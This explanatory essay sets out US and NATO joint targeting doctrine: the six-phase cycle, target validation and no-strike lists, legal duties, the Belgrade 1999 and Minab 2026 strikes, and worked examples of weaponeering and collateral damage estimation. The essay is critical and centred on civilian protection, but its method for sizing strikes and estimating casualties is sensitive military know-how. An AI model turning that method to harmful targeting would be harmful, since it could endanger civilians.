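# Human judgment in the joint targeting cycle: deliberate and dynamic targeting in US and NATO doctrine

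## What is the joint targeting cycle, and where do people decide in it?

US and NATO commanders use joint targeting to choose what their forces will act against, rank those targets, and match a weapon or other means to each. "Joint" means that more than one armed service takes part. For example, soldiers may find a target, air force planners may assign aircraft to it, and a warship may end up firing at it. The joint targeting cycle has six phases. It starts with a commander's objectives and ends with a judgment of what the strikes achieved, which informs the next cycle.

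Two doctrine manuals describe the process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, publish *Joint Publication 3-60* (September 2018), and NATO publishes *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021). The two match closely in structure, and NATO adopted the US method for estimating civilian harm. They differ on definitions, points of law and some staff procedures, and the United States recorded ten reservations at the front of NATO's text.

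### What a target is

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. It may be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organization, or something virtual. A targeting staff is interested in a target's function, such as a bridge's use for carrying enemy supplies. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* makes it a basic tenet that no potential target matters merely because it exists.

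A target in this sense is only a candidate for engagement. NATO warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack, and requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Engagement also does not have to involve an attack. The U.S. Air Force gives the example of a commander who wants to hide a deployment from an enemy that receives satellite images. Bombing the receiving station is out of the question before fighting starts, but diplomats might persuade a third country not to sell the images, or the United States might buy them first.

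The allies do not fully agree on what counts as a target. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can create a physical or psychological effect, including a change in attitudes. The United States finds this too broad and reserves the right to use its own definition in coalition operations. Germany raised the opposite objection, holding that targets can come from any actor the commander's plan addresses, whether or not that actor is an adversary.

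### The commander and the staff

The joint force commander, whom NATO calls the Commander Joint Task Force, commands a force that combines several services, for a region or for a single operation. This officer answers to political leaders. In the US system, the president and the secretary of defense give strategic guidance, and one of them must review planned action against "sensitive" targets, such as those where a strike is likely to cause heavy civilian harm or a diplomatic crisis. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, approves the broad sets of permissible targets and the rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom troops may use force. Component commanders serve under the joint force commander. They run the air, land, maritime and special operations forces, nominate targets and carry out the strikes.

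Three staffs do most of the supporting work. The intelligence staff (J-2) studies how the adversary's systems work and builds a file on each potential target. In the US system, it also keeps the no-strike list of places and entities that law or policy protects. The operations staff (J-3) directs the fighting, maintains the rules of engagement and manages the lists of approved targets. The legal adviser reviews the choice of targets and forces against the law and the rules of engagement. NATO also requires a gender adviser in target development. The United States does not endorse this requirement, since its own doctrine requires only intelligence, operations and legal review.

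NATO is plain about where responsibility lies: commanders are responsible for targeting, and lawyers support them.

### Analysing, advising, deciding, confirming

That division of labour points to four kinds of human act: analysing, advising, deciding and confirming. Suppose an analyst works out from photographs and intercepted calls that a warehouse holds rockets. A lawyer advises the commander that attacking it would be lawful. The commander decides to approve the attack, and only this act commits the force. On arrival, the pilot confirms that the building is the one in the order and that no bus has since parked beside it.

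Both manuals contain these distinctions, though neither sorts the work into these four categories. NATO describes the estimate of civilian harm as an aid to the commander's judgment, not a replacement for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that, for planned targets, the steps taken during execution "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", though they allow that the result may be a change or a cancellation. So a person who confirms a target can stop the strike, but starts from someone else's decision. Analysts approve nothing, so their influence is easy to miss, but a commander working through a target list mostly chooses among targets that analysts have already found and described.

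### The six phases

The table gives the American name of each phase, with NATO's wording where it differs.

| Phase | Human decision | Who decides | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance, and intent (NATO puts intent first) | What to achieve, what comes first, what is off limits, and who may approve what | Joint force commander, within political direction | Targeting guidance; in NATO, a targeting annex to the operation plan |
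| 2. Target development and prioritization (NATO: target development) | Whether a candidate is a valid target | Joint force commander, or a board or officer with delegated authority | Lists of valid targets, some carrying restrictions |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which means to recommend, given their likely effects and the likely civilian harm | Mainly component staffs, who analyse and advise | Pairings of weapons and targets; harm estimates |
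| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment (NATO adds "force planning") | Whether to approve, amend or reject the ranked list | Joint force commander or a delegate | Approved joint prioritized target list |
| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Whether to carry out, change or cancel a planned strike, and whether to attack something newly found | Component commanders, officers with authority to approve an attack, and the crews | Mission plans and strikes |
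| 6. Combat assessment (NATO: assessment) | Whether the strike worked and whether to strike again | Intelligence and operations staffs judge and recommend; a commander decides | Damage assessment; advice on further strikes |

Some paperwork differs between US and NATO doctrine, but the differences don't change who makes each decision. US staffs draft the ranked target list in the second phase and issue orders to the forces in the fourth, while NATO places each step one phase later. The United States also calls the list the joint *integrated* prioritized target list.

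Although the phases are numbered, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the cycle as iterative and not rigidly sequential, with some steps running at the same time. One staff may be assessing last night's strikes while another assigns aircraft for tomorrow and a third builds target files for next month. The most visible decision comes in the fourth phase, but decisions in the first may have wider effects, because that is when the commander sets the priorities, the criteria for identifying targets and the delegations of authority that everyone else will work under. In the fifth phase, people mainly confirm earlier decisions about targets already on the plan, but somebody must make a new decision about any target that has just appeared.

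### Deliberate and dynamic targeting, and combat engagement

Doctrine's main division is based on the difference between those two situations. *Deliberate targeting* covers targets that a staff knows exist and has planned action against. Some are *scheduled*, with a set time of attack. Others are *on-call*, meaning the staff has planned the action but set no time because the commander expects to locate the target later. *Dynamic targeting* covers targets that a force finds or selects too late for that planning. It takes place in the current operations period, usually the present 24 hours.

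The Joint Chiefs of Staff also divide dynamic targets into two kinds. *Unscheduled* targets are already known and listed, but no one nominated them for this round, they ranked too low, or the staff did not expect a chance to reach them. *Unanticipated* targets are unknown, or nobody expected to find them in the area. The distinction matters for human judgment because someone has already studied an unscheduled target and found it valid, whereas people must do all of that work quickly for an unanticipated one. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but allow a dynamic target to go forward with less detail on file. At a minimum, they require enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for acting against it.

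Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in when the force identifies the target and how much time is left to plan. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, since its planning cycle is flexible enough to include most mobile targets.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap in on-call targets. Staffs plan action against these targets through the deliberate process, but forces normally carry it out through the dynamic process, a short series of steps from finding the target to assessing the strike. A mobile missile launcher is a typical example. Planners may know that it exists, why it matters and which weapon would destroy it, and lack only its location.

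The Joint Chiefs reproduce an account from Afghanistan that fits this description, though they do not label it on-call. In 2003 a US-led task force chose a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and followed it with intercepted signals, human sources and imagery until it showed a pattern. Other teams used radio broadcasts and posters to warn friendly civilians away from the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. The force checked the surroundings for likely civilian harm, and an AC-130 gunship identified the target, received clearance and attacked, killing eight enemy fighters by the military's own assessment. The target had been chosen and civilians warned before that night, but identification, a new check of the surroundings and clearance to fire were left until then. The account does not record who gave the clearance.

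NATO recognizes a third category, *combat engagement*, which the American manual of 2018 lacks. It covers action against an adversary, under the law and the rules of engagement, when events are too immediate for deliberate or dynamic targeting. An example might be a patrol that comes upon enemy fighters who have not yet seen it. With no staff in reach, the people on the spot have to identify, decide and confirm more or less in one act, guided by the rules of engagement and their training. NATO keeps this category apart from self-defence, which its targeting procedures do not limit. Belgium complained that NATO's diagram of these categories could suggest that the law of armed conflict does not apply in self-defence, and put on record that it does.

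### The law that applies throughout

Three legal duties bind people in every phase. *Distinction* requires them to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires them to take every feasible step to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. A step is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances and on the information reasonably available. Precaution also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

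No number defines "excessive" civilian harm. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by a mechanistic or numeric process alone. NATO adds that people at all levels are responsible, and that those who carry out an attack must rely on the facts they have and those they should reasonably have obtained. Confirming the facts is therefore a legal duty as well as a technical check. Commanders may set stricter limits than the law does, but they may not loosen the legal ones.

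The rule for cases of doubt is less settled. Under NATO's rule, an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, counts as civilian if there is doubt about whether it contributes to military action. The United States recorded its disagreement in 2021. Its position then was that customary law contained no such presumption for objects or persons, and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows.

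### The standing of the texts

The September 2018 edition appears to be the latest full text of JP 3-60 open to the public. A newer one may exist, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* (March 2025) lists *Joint Targeting* without an edition date, and only holders of a military access card can open the current joint publications online. If there is a newer edition, it has kept the same outline, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) uses the same six phases under the same names. NATO's manual refers to version C of the supporting American instruction on no-strike lists and civilian harm estimates, while the school now refers to version E.

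The public text of AJP-3.9 is Edition B, version 1, of November 2021. The British government hosts it on a page titled *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting (AJP-3.9)* (2017), last updated that same month. NATO may have replaced the edition since.

Both manuals set out how staffs should work. The Joint Chiefs call theirs authoritative and expect commanders to follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. NATO offers its manual as guidance. Both leave room for variation, with "normally" and "should" on almost every page, and a joint force commander may keep the authority to approve the target list or delegate it. Different people can therefore make the same decision in two operations under the same doctrine, and a reader needs the record of a particular operation to learn who made it there.

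## Who decides that something is a target?

In US and NATO doctrine, something becomes a valid target in the second phase of the cycle, target development. Analysts find and describe a candidate, and intelligence staff check the description. The joint force commander or a delegate then accepts it as valid, after hearing from operations staff and a lawyer. At that point nobody has ranked it against other targets or approved a strike. An invented military fuel depot on the edge of a town, 150 metres from a housing block, will serve as an example of who does what.

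### How the depot comes to notice

Analysts are supposed to start with *target system analysis* rather than with the depot's tanks on a satellite image. A target system is a set of connected things that together produce something the adversary needs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of the petroleum industry, which runs from oil wells through pipelines, pumping stations and refineries to the tanks and loading yards that supply the users. Analysts divide the system into components, the components into individual targets, and the targets into elements, such as a depot's pumps. They study the whole system because a target's importance depends mainly on its relationship to the other targets.

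Analysts then estimate the depot's *criticality*, meaning how much the system depends on it, and its *vulnerability* to damage or disruption. Suppose it supplies two armoured brigades that carry enough fuel for four days. Losing the depot would not slow them until that fuel ran out, a delay that the Joint Chiefs call the target's *depth*. If engineers could repair the depot in three days (its *recuperation* time), a single strike might not slow the brigades at all. Spare fuel tanks would give the depot *cushion*, the capacity to absorb damage and keep operating. These estimates may lead an analyst to drop the depot in favour of a better target, such as a pumping station further up the line.

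These figures are partly guesswork. The four-day figure might come from someone counting tanker trucks and assuming they were full. The Joint Chiefs let staffs shorten the analysis in a crisis, but still require the same minimum intelligence as for dynamic targets.

### What goes into the folder

If the analyst thinks the depot is worth pursuing, it becomes a *target development nomination* and the staff opens an electronic target folder. The folder is a set of linked web pages containing the intelligence, planning and legal information on the target, stored in a central database under an identification code. Everyone who works on the target later will use this folder, so an early mistake in it can carry over into their work.

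Target development has three stages, each requiring a minimum of information. At the *basic* stage, NATO requires identification, location, function, significance and a description. For the depot, a set of coordinates, an image and a page of text might be enough.

In the *intermediate* stage, analysts establish more fully what the depot does, including whose trucks load there, how often, and whether it also supplies the town's buses or the boilers in the housing block. These facts affect both its military value and its legal status. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the depot goes on the candidate target list, which holds entities that nobody has yet validated.

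The *advanced* stage supplies what planners need for an attack. Analysts choose aimpoints, which for a guided bomb are precisely measured three-dimensional coordinates, and specialists work out which weapons would work against the target. Because the detailed weapons calculations take a lot of work, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve them for targets that someone has nominated for action or placed on the prioritized list. NATO doesn't start the advanced stage until someone declares a crisis. A commander can therefore accept the depot as valid before anyone has decided which tank to hit or formally estimated the danger to people in the housing block. That estimate normally comes in the third phase.

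### Quality control, vetting and validation

A candidate may go through three different checks, and it is easy to confuse them because all three involve somebody reviewing the folder.

In *quality control*, the intelligence staff checks whether its own intelligence about the target is accurate, and the findings inform the people who will validate the target. For the depot, reviewers would check whether the coordinates fall on the tanks, how old the image is, and whether the claim that army trucks load there comes from several sources or from one.

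In US doctrine, *vetting* is an optional review by national intelligence agencies outside the commander's own staff. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that the commander thinks the staff could easily have mistaken for something else, or that may also have a civilian use. They advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and leave too few analysts for the risky cases. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The purpose of vetting is to clarify the risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". If an agency replied that the army had abandoned the depot last year, the commander would still have the authority to attack it, but the legal duty to verify targets would make the attack very hard to defend. NATO removed vetting from its 2021 manual because it considers vetting a national responsibility.

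The operations staff leads *validation*, which decides whether the depot may go on a list of valid targets. The staff checks that acting against it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. NATO's version also checks the accuracy and credibility of the sources, so it overlaps with quality control. The US Joint Chiefs say candidates are validated "once vetted", although vetting is optional. Presumably a target that nobody sends out for vetting goes straight to validation.

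NATO makes this decision at the Target Validation Board. The joint task force commander, or a staff branch to which the commander delegates the role, chairs the board with support from operations staff, intelligence staff and the legal adviser. The targeting annex of the operation plan states who has authority to validate targets. At the board, an operations officer might explain how losing the depot would slow the two brigades, an intelligence officer might describe the evidence, and the lawyer might ask about the boilers. The chair then decides whether the target is valid and, if so, which list to put it on. NATO requires formal records of the decision and the advice behind it.

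The American manual calls only for "a target validation board or similar body" and makes the joint force commander ultimately responsible for validation.

The board's weakness is that its members may all rely on the same folder. They can question a source or ask for a new image, but if the folder is clear and complete but wrong about what is at the coordinates, an operations officer or a lawyer has little reason to do either.

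### Which list the depot goes on

| List | What it holds | Where the example fits |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate target list | Entities in development that nobody has validated | The depot, after intermediate development |
| Joint target list | Validated targets | The depot, if the board accepts it without restrictions |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits on the action allowed | The depot, if the commander forbids, say, an attack in daytime |
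| No-strike list | Places and entities that law or policy protects | A clinic on the ground floor of the housing block |

Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, a validated target goes on either the joint target list or the restricted target list. In NATO doctrine, the restricted list is part of the joint list. In both systems a restricted target is still a lawful military target, and the restriction may have nothing to do with civilians. The Joint Chiefs give the example of mobile phone towers that the adversary uses but friendly forces also need. When NATO restricts a target, it must specify exactly what is limited, how long the restriction lasts and who may lift it.

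The no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict, so unlike the other three lists, it is not a target list. The Joint Chiefs say that staffs update it continuously. But the list can protect a place only if someone has recorded it at the right location, so a building's absence from the list is not evidence that the building is military.

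A staff can also take a target off a list. The Joint Chiefs want clear procedures for doing so, but they warn commanders to consider the wider effect, since removing one seemingly isolated target may make the rest of the list ineffective. If the plan depends on cutting off the brigades' fuel at four depots, an officer who doubts that one of them should be a target is questioning the whole plan. That seems to me to discourage officers from speaking up, even if nobody intends it.

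### Where the United States departs from NATO

Three of the American reservations to NATO's manual affect the judgment at this stage, and the most basic concerns doubt. Suppose the depot began as a civilian business, and the only sign of military use is one blurred image of green trucks. Under NATO's presumption, the depot would count as civilian until the staff resolved the doubt. The rule follows Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most NATO members have joined and the United States has not. The argument for the rule is that the attacker should have to find out, because people in a building cannot argue their side before a strike and nobody can undo a mistake. The United States objected in 2021 that combat may not allow such certainty. That objection has some force here too, since an enemy that hides its fuel in civilian depots would benefit from the doubt this creates.

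The gap narrowed in July 2023, when the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders still have to judge how much information is enough, and two reasonable officers could disagree about the same blurred image.

The allies also disagree about *dual-use* objects, which serve both military and civilian purposes. If the depot fuels the brigades and heats the housing block, it may or may not be a military objective under NATO's text, and the staff must settle this before weighing the civilian harm. Germany called this legally incorrect. In its view, a dual-use object is a military objective by definition, because it lost its protection through its military use, and an object without any military use cannot be dual-use.

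The American objection matters more in practice because it concerns places on the no-strike list. NATO would allow an attack on such a place only if its protected function had ended. An empty hospital used as a command post could qualify, but one that still treats patients would keep its protected status. The United States argues that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that NATO's wording would let an enemy shield a headquarters by putting it in a working hospital. The American position leaves the patients' lives to a judgment about proportionality, which NATO's wording avoids by ruling out the attack while the hospital still treats them. Even on the American view, the Geneva Conventions generally require a warning before a hospital loses its special protection, and the expected harm must not be excessive.

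The third reservation rejects mandatory review by a gender adviser. NATO wants this adviser to help staffs see how an action would affect women, men, boys and girls differently, and links the role to the UN Security Council's resolutions on women, peace and security. An adviser reviewing the depot might point out who is at home in the housing block during the working day. An American staff has no equivalent post in target development. It could learn the same facts from its civil affairs officers, whom the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect to advise on protecting civilians, but the target could also go forward without anyone having asked who is at home.

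All these rules depend on someone knowing, or at least suspecting, that a place has a civilian use. In Belgrade in 1999, and apparently in Minab in 2026, the people who approved the target thought it was something else.

### Belgrade, 1999: the wrong location

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the location the planners had selected. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July.

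The CIA had proposed attacking the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that dealt in military equipment. The CIA had the correct street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed a precise location. An intelligence officer consulted two commercial maps and a US government map from 1997. None of them marked the directorate or showed the embassy in its current place. The officer then estimated the position by comparing the address with building numbers on other streets, using a land navigation technique that soldiers learn for locating distant points. The technique can lead someone to roughly the right part of a town, but Tenet called it wholly unsuitable for aiming a bomb. The directorate was actually about 300 metres from the building the officer picked.

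Several later reviews missed the error. Satellite images showed no flag or seal identifying the building as an embassy. The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had visited the new building, but the military and intelligence databases still had the old address. A search for protected sites near the target therefore found nothing. Staff at the US military's European Command also checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database entry, but an analyst had created that entry for the same nomination. The two matched because they came from the same source, and Tenet acknowledged that the check was circular.

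One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the directorate and telephoned colleagues about it, but the mission went ahead. Even this officer did not know that the building was an embassy. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation, and in October 1999 the *Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the attack had been deliberate. American and British officials denied it.

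NATO's current definition of positive identification has two components, function and location. The CIA correctly identified the directorate's function but got its location wrong. Additional reviewers made little difference because nobody gave them an independent way to find the address. Tenet said that agencies would have to report when foreign embassies moved. This was a sensible fix for embassies, but it did not cover other buildings whose use had changed.

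### Minab, 2026: an old function

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded, including casualties at an adjacent pharmacy. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to a CNN story republished by Egypt Independent.

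The United States has not published an official account of the cause. As of June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force. Members of Congress complained in a letter of 8 October, published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), that the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings. Public knowledge of the investigation therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

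Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible for the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later, The New York Times (2026) also described a preliminary finding of US responsibility, and added that outdated information had been used. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, had relied on target coordinates based on that information.

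The site's history makes this explanation plausible. The school's plot had once been part of the Guard's naval base, and the Times found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documented the school's website and years of online activity. Reuters also found that the same barrage hit at least six buildings inside the base. This fits a staff that still counted the school as one of the base's buildings because its information about the building's use was about ten years out of date, even though it had the right location.

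Unlike the embassy in Belgrade, the school had plenty of visible clues for analysts to notice. Quality control was the natural place to catch them, since intelligence staff should check then how old the information is. Optional vetting offered less protection because a commander requests it for targets that seem uncertain, and a building recorded as part of a naval base might not have seemed uncertain. A lawyer working from that record would also have seen a military objective.

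Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. Their claim is more serious than the finding about old data, but the evidence for it is much weaker, because it comes from one news organization's anonymous sources. If it is correct, it also matters legally, because NATO tells commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, and it would be hard to argue that looking at a recent image was not feasible.

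It remains unclear who failed to check the data, and why. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, and gave this as the reason for the delay after Central Command received the investigators' findings in April. Yet CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a case. The October letter adds that Central Command's staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm had reportedly fallen from more than ten people to one full-time employee. Their work included knowing the locations of places such as schools. It has not been proven that those cuts contributed to the strike.

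Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. A school can lose its protection if it is used for military purposes, but the reported findings indicate that the school was attacked because it was misidentified, not because of how Iran was using it. Experts told the Post that being beside a Revolutionary Guard compound, or even inside it, did not make the school a legitimate target.

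The role of AI is also unsettled. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports targeting decisions, to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article republished by UNDEF, the Argentine defence university. Maven's use in the campaign does not establish that it selected the school, but the old data does not rule that out, since an outdated record could cause a program to err as easily as an analyst. The Pentagon's unpublished findings may show whether a program or an analyst put the school forward, and whether anyone had ever entered it on the no-strike list.

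## How are weapon effects and civilian harm estimated, and what is left to judge?

Suppose the board has accepted the fuel depot as a valid target. In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staffs work out what could put it out of action and what else the attack would damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide this work into four steps. First, analysts identify the parts the depot can't work without. Second, planners match weapons or other means to those parts. Third, they drop any option that isn't feasible, for instance because the commander has no authority to use lethal force in the country concerned. Fourth, they estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.

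The second step includes *weaponeering*, or working out which weapons, and how many, are needed for a given effect on a target. Weaponeering and the estimate of civilian harm both produce numbers, but people choose many of the inputs.

### How many bombs?

Weaponeers start with the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and delivery details such as the bomb's angle of fall. A US military body, the Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, supplies the data and software. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reports in *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* that these tools supported more than 500 strike packages in fiscal year 2025. A much simpler textbook formula shows the basic logic.

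A weapon's accuracy is often expressed as its *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius around the aimpoint within which half the weapons land. If the misses scatter equally in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the chance of landing within a distance R is:

**chance = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)**

When R equals the CEP, the formula gives 0.5, as the definition requires. At twice the CEP it gives about 0.94.

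Suppose the planners aim at the depot's pump house with a guided bomb that has a CEP of 10 metres. The bomb must land within its effective radius of 12 metres to wreck the pumps, and nine bombs in ten work properly. All these figures are invented. The chance of landing close enough is 1 − 0.5^(1.44), or about 0.63. Multiplying by the reliability of 0.9 gives a chance of success of about 0.57 for one bomb. The chance that two bombs both fail is 0.43 × 0.43, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.81. With three bombs, it is about 0.92.

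The number of bombs to send is still a judgment, because it depends on how high a chance of success the commander wants. A 0.8 chance requires two bombs, 0.9 requires three, and 0.95 requires four. Someone also has to decide what counts as success, since a direct hit achieves little if engineers can repair the pumps before the brigades run short of fuel.

The calculation for several bombs also assumes that each one misses or fails independently, which is untrue if they all have the same wrong coordinates. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the pump house is somewhere else, the chance of success falls from 0.81 to 0.73 with two bombs and from 0.92 to 0.83 with three. No number of bombs can raise it above 0.9. The bombs that hit the embassy in Belgrade had the wrong coordinates, so using more would have increased the damage to the embassy without hitting the intended target.

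American planners allow for imprecise coordinates. They combine the radius that contains 90 percent of delivery errors with the radius that contains 90 percent of target location errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A CEP of 10 metres corresponds to a 90 percent delivery radius of about 18 metres. With a location error of 24 metres, the combined radius would be 30 metres. This covers a slightly misplaced point on the right building, but not the error of about 300 metres that the officer made in Belgrade.

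### The five levels of collateral damage estimation

*Collateral damage estimation* is a standard method for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. The newest full public text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The current edition, CJCSI 3160.01E of 31 July 2024, is not public. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers five levels, and NATO's school at Molesworth in England uses the same course material, as do schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands. The outline below is therefore probably still right, but its thresholds and multipliers are those of 2015.

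At each of the first four levels, the analyst draws a zone around the target or aimpoint, using a radius from official tables. Inside the zone, the risk to civilians is above a set threshold. If the analyst finds nothing civilian there, the result is "low" and the analysis normally stops. Otherwise the result is "high", and the analyst moves to a level with a smaller zone but tighter limits on the weapon.

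| Level | What the analyst asks | Limits that come with a "low" result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Has someone identified the target and confirmed that it is valid? Does it also have a civilian use? Could a strike release toxic material? Is anything civilian within reach of the widest-ranging conventional weapon effects? | Almost none |
| 2. General analysis | Is anything civilian within the general radius for precision-guided weapons? | Precision-guided weapons only |
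| 3. Weaponeering analysis | Is anything civilian within the radius for this particular warhead and fuze? | A specified warhead, and sometimes a delayed fuze |
| 4. Refined analysis | Would the blast damage nearby buildings, given how they are built? | The weapon must normally explode underground or inside the target |
| 5. Casualty analysis | How many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause? | The earlier limits, and sometimes a time of day |

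For the first three levels, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open in a summer uniform. At Level 4, analysts assume that civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building, and the threshold is 1 percent for structural damage from blast. At Level 5, analysts must still count people in a known outdoor place, such as a market.

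No one estimates how many casualties a strike would cause until Level 5. A "low" at Level 3 means that the analyst found nothing civilian inside the zone, and that finding depends on what the analyst could see or look up. Targets with both a civilian and a military use, among others, go to Level 5 whatever the earlier results. The depot is such a target if it heats the housing block as well as fuelling the brigades.

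The limits on the weapon can also make the attack less likely to succeed. Suppose burying the bomb before it explodes would protect the neighbours from fragments but cut its effective radius against the pumps from 12 metres to 8. The planners would then need five bombs instead of two for a 0.8 chance of success. They might reasonably keep the surface fuze and accept a higher estimate of civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as balancing risks to the mission, the force and civilians.

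### Moving the strike from night to day

If the planners keep the surface fuze and the housing block lies inside the Level 3 zone, the 2015 method takes them straight to Level 5. For each affected building, the analyst calculates:

**casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

The casualty factor for people indoors is 1.0 if any part of the building is in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building is only in the outer half. The block is 150 metres from the depot, so with an invented radius of 180 metres it is in the outer half and its factor is 0.25. The clinic on the block's ground floor is open only by day, and for this calculation the depot has no civilian use.

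| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, night / day | Factor | Casualties, night / day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 20,000 | 4 / 1 | 0.25 | 20 / 5 |
| Clinic | 4,000 | 0 / 8 | 0.25 | 0 / 8 |
| Total | | | | 20 / 13 |

Moving the strike from night to day reduces the estimate from 20 to 13. If nobody had recorded the clinic, the daytime figure would have been 5, and the advantage of a day strike would have looked much larger than it was. If displaced families had doubled the number of people in the flats, the estimates would have been 40 by night and 18 by day. A bigger bomb whose inner zone reached the block would multiply the original figures by four, even if the affected area stayed the same.

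The analyst takes the densities from a regional table of how many people normally occupy each kind of building, unless someone has better local information. The table also has a column for special events such as religious holidays. The worksheet has no entry for the number of guided bombs aimed at the same point, so sending three instead of two would raise the chance of wrecking the pumps without changing the casualty estimate.

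### What the estimate leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the method leaves out civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as people walking or driving past. It also assumes that weapons work as designed and omits secondary explosions, such as those from fuel tanks for military equipment. The estimate for a fuel depot could therefore miss much of the danger, although the analyst does have to consider uncontrollable fires at Level 1. Formal estimates are not required for guns of up to 105 mm, the calibre of the largest gun on an AC-130, when they are fired directly from aircraft.

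Other assumptions in the method are deliberately cautious. The official tables use rounded-up radii and allow for the least accurate guidance system, and the analyst also rounds up the final casualty figure. These precautions don't account for the people the method leaves out.

The estimate's most important omission is the risk of misidentifying the target. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The analyst must confirm that someone has identified the target, but is not responsible for identifying it. If imagery less than 90 days old is unavailable, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk. The analyst normally includes people inside the target in the civilian count only if the analyst knows that it has a civilian use or that the enemy is holding human shields there. Under these rules, if a staff had listed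 a school as a military building and aimed at it, the estimate would have left out the children inside.

A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows two other omissions. According to the Pentagon's account, reported by the trade publication Defense Daily, American forces used a guided bomb of about 500 pounds with a delayed fuze against two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The investigating officer found that the general who approved the strike had not known about the civilians, and would not have approved it if he had. The method encourages weapons like this fairly small guided bomb with a delayed fuze, but the planners did not know about the explosives or most of the people there.

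### How accurate are the estimates?

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its estimation process was rigorous and that it routinely updated the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. But it also said that statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduced civilian casualties were generally impractical, because too many other things, including the enemy's actions, affect the outcome.

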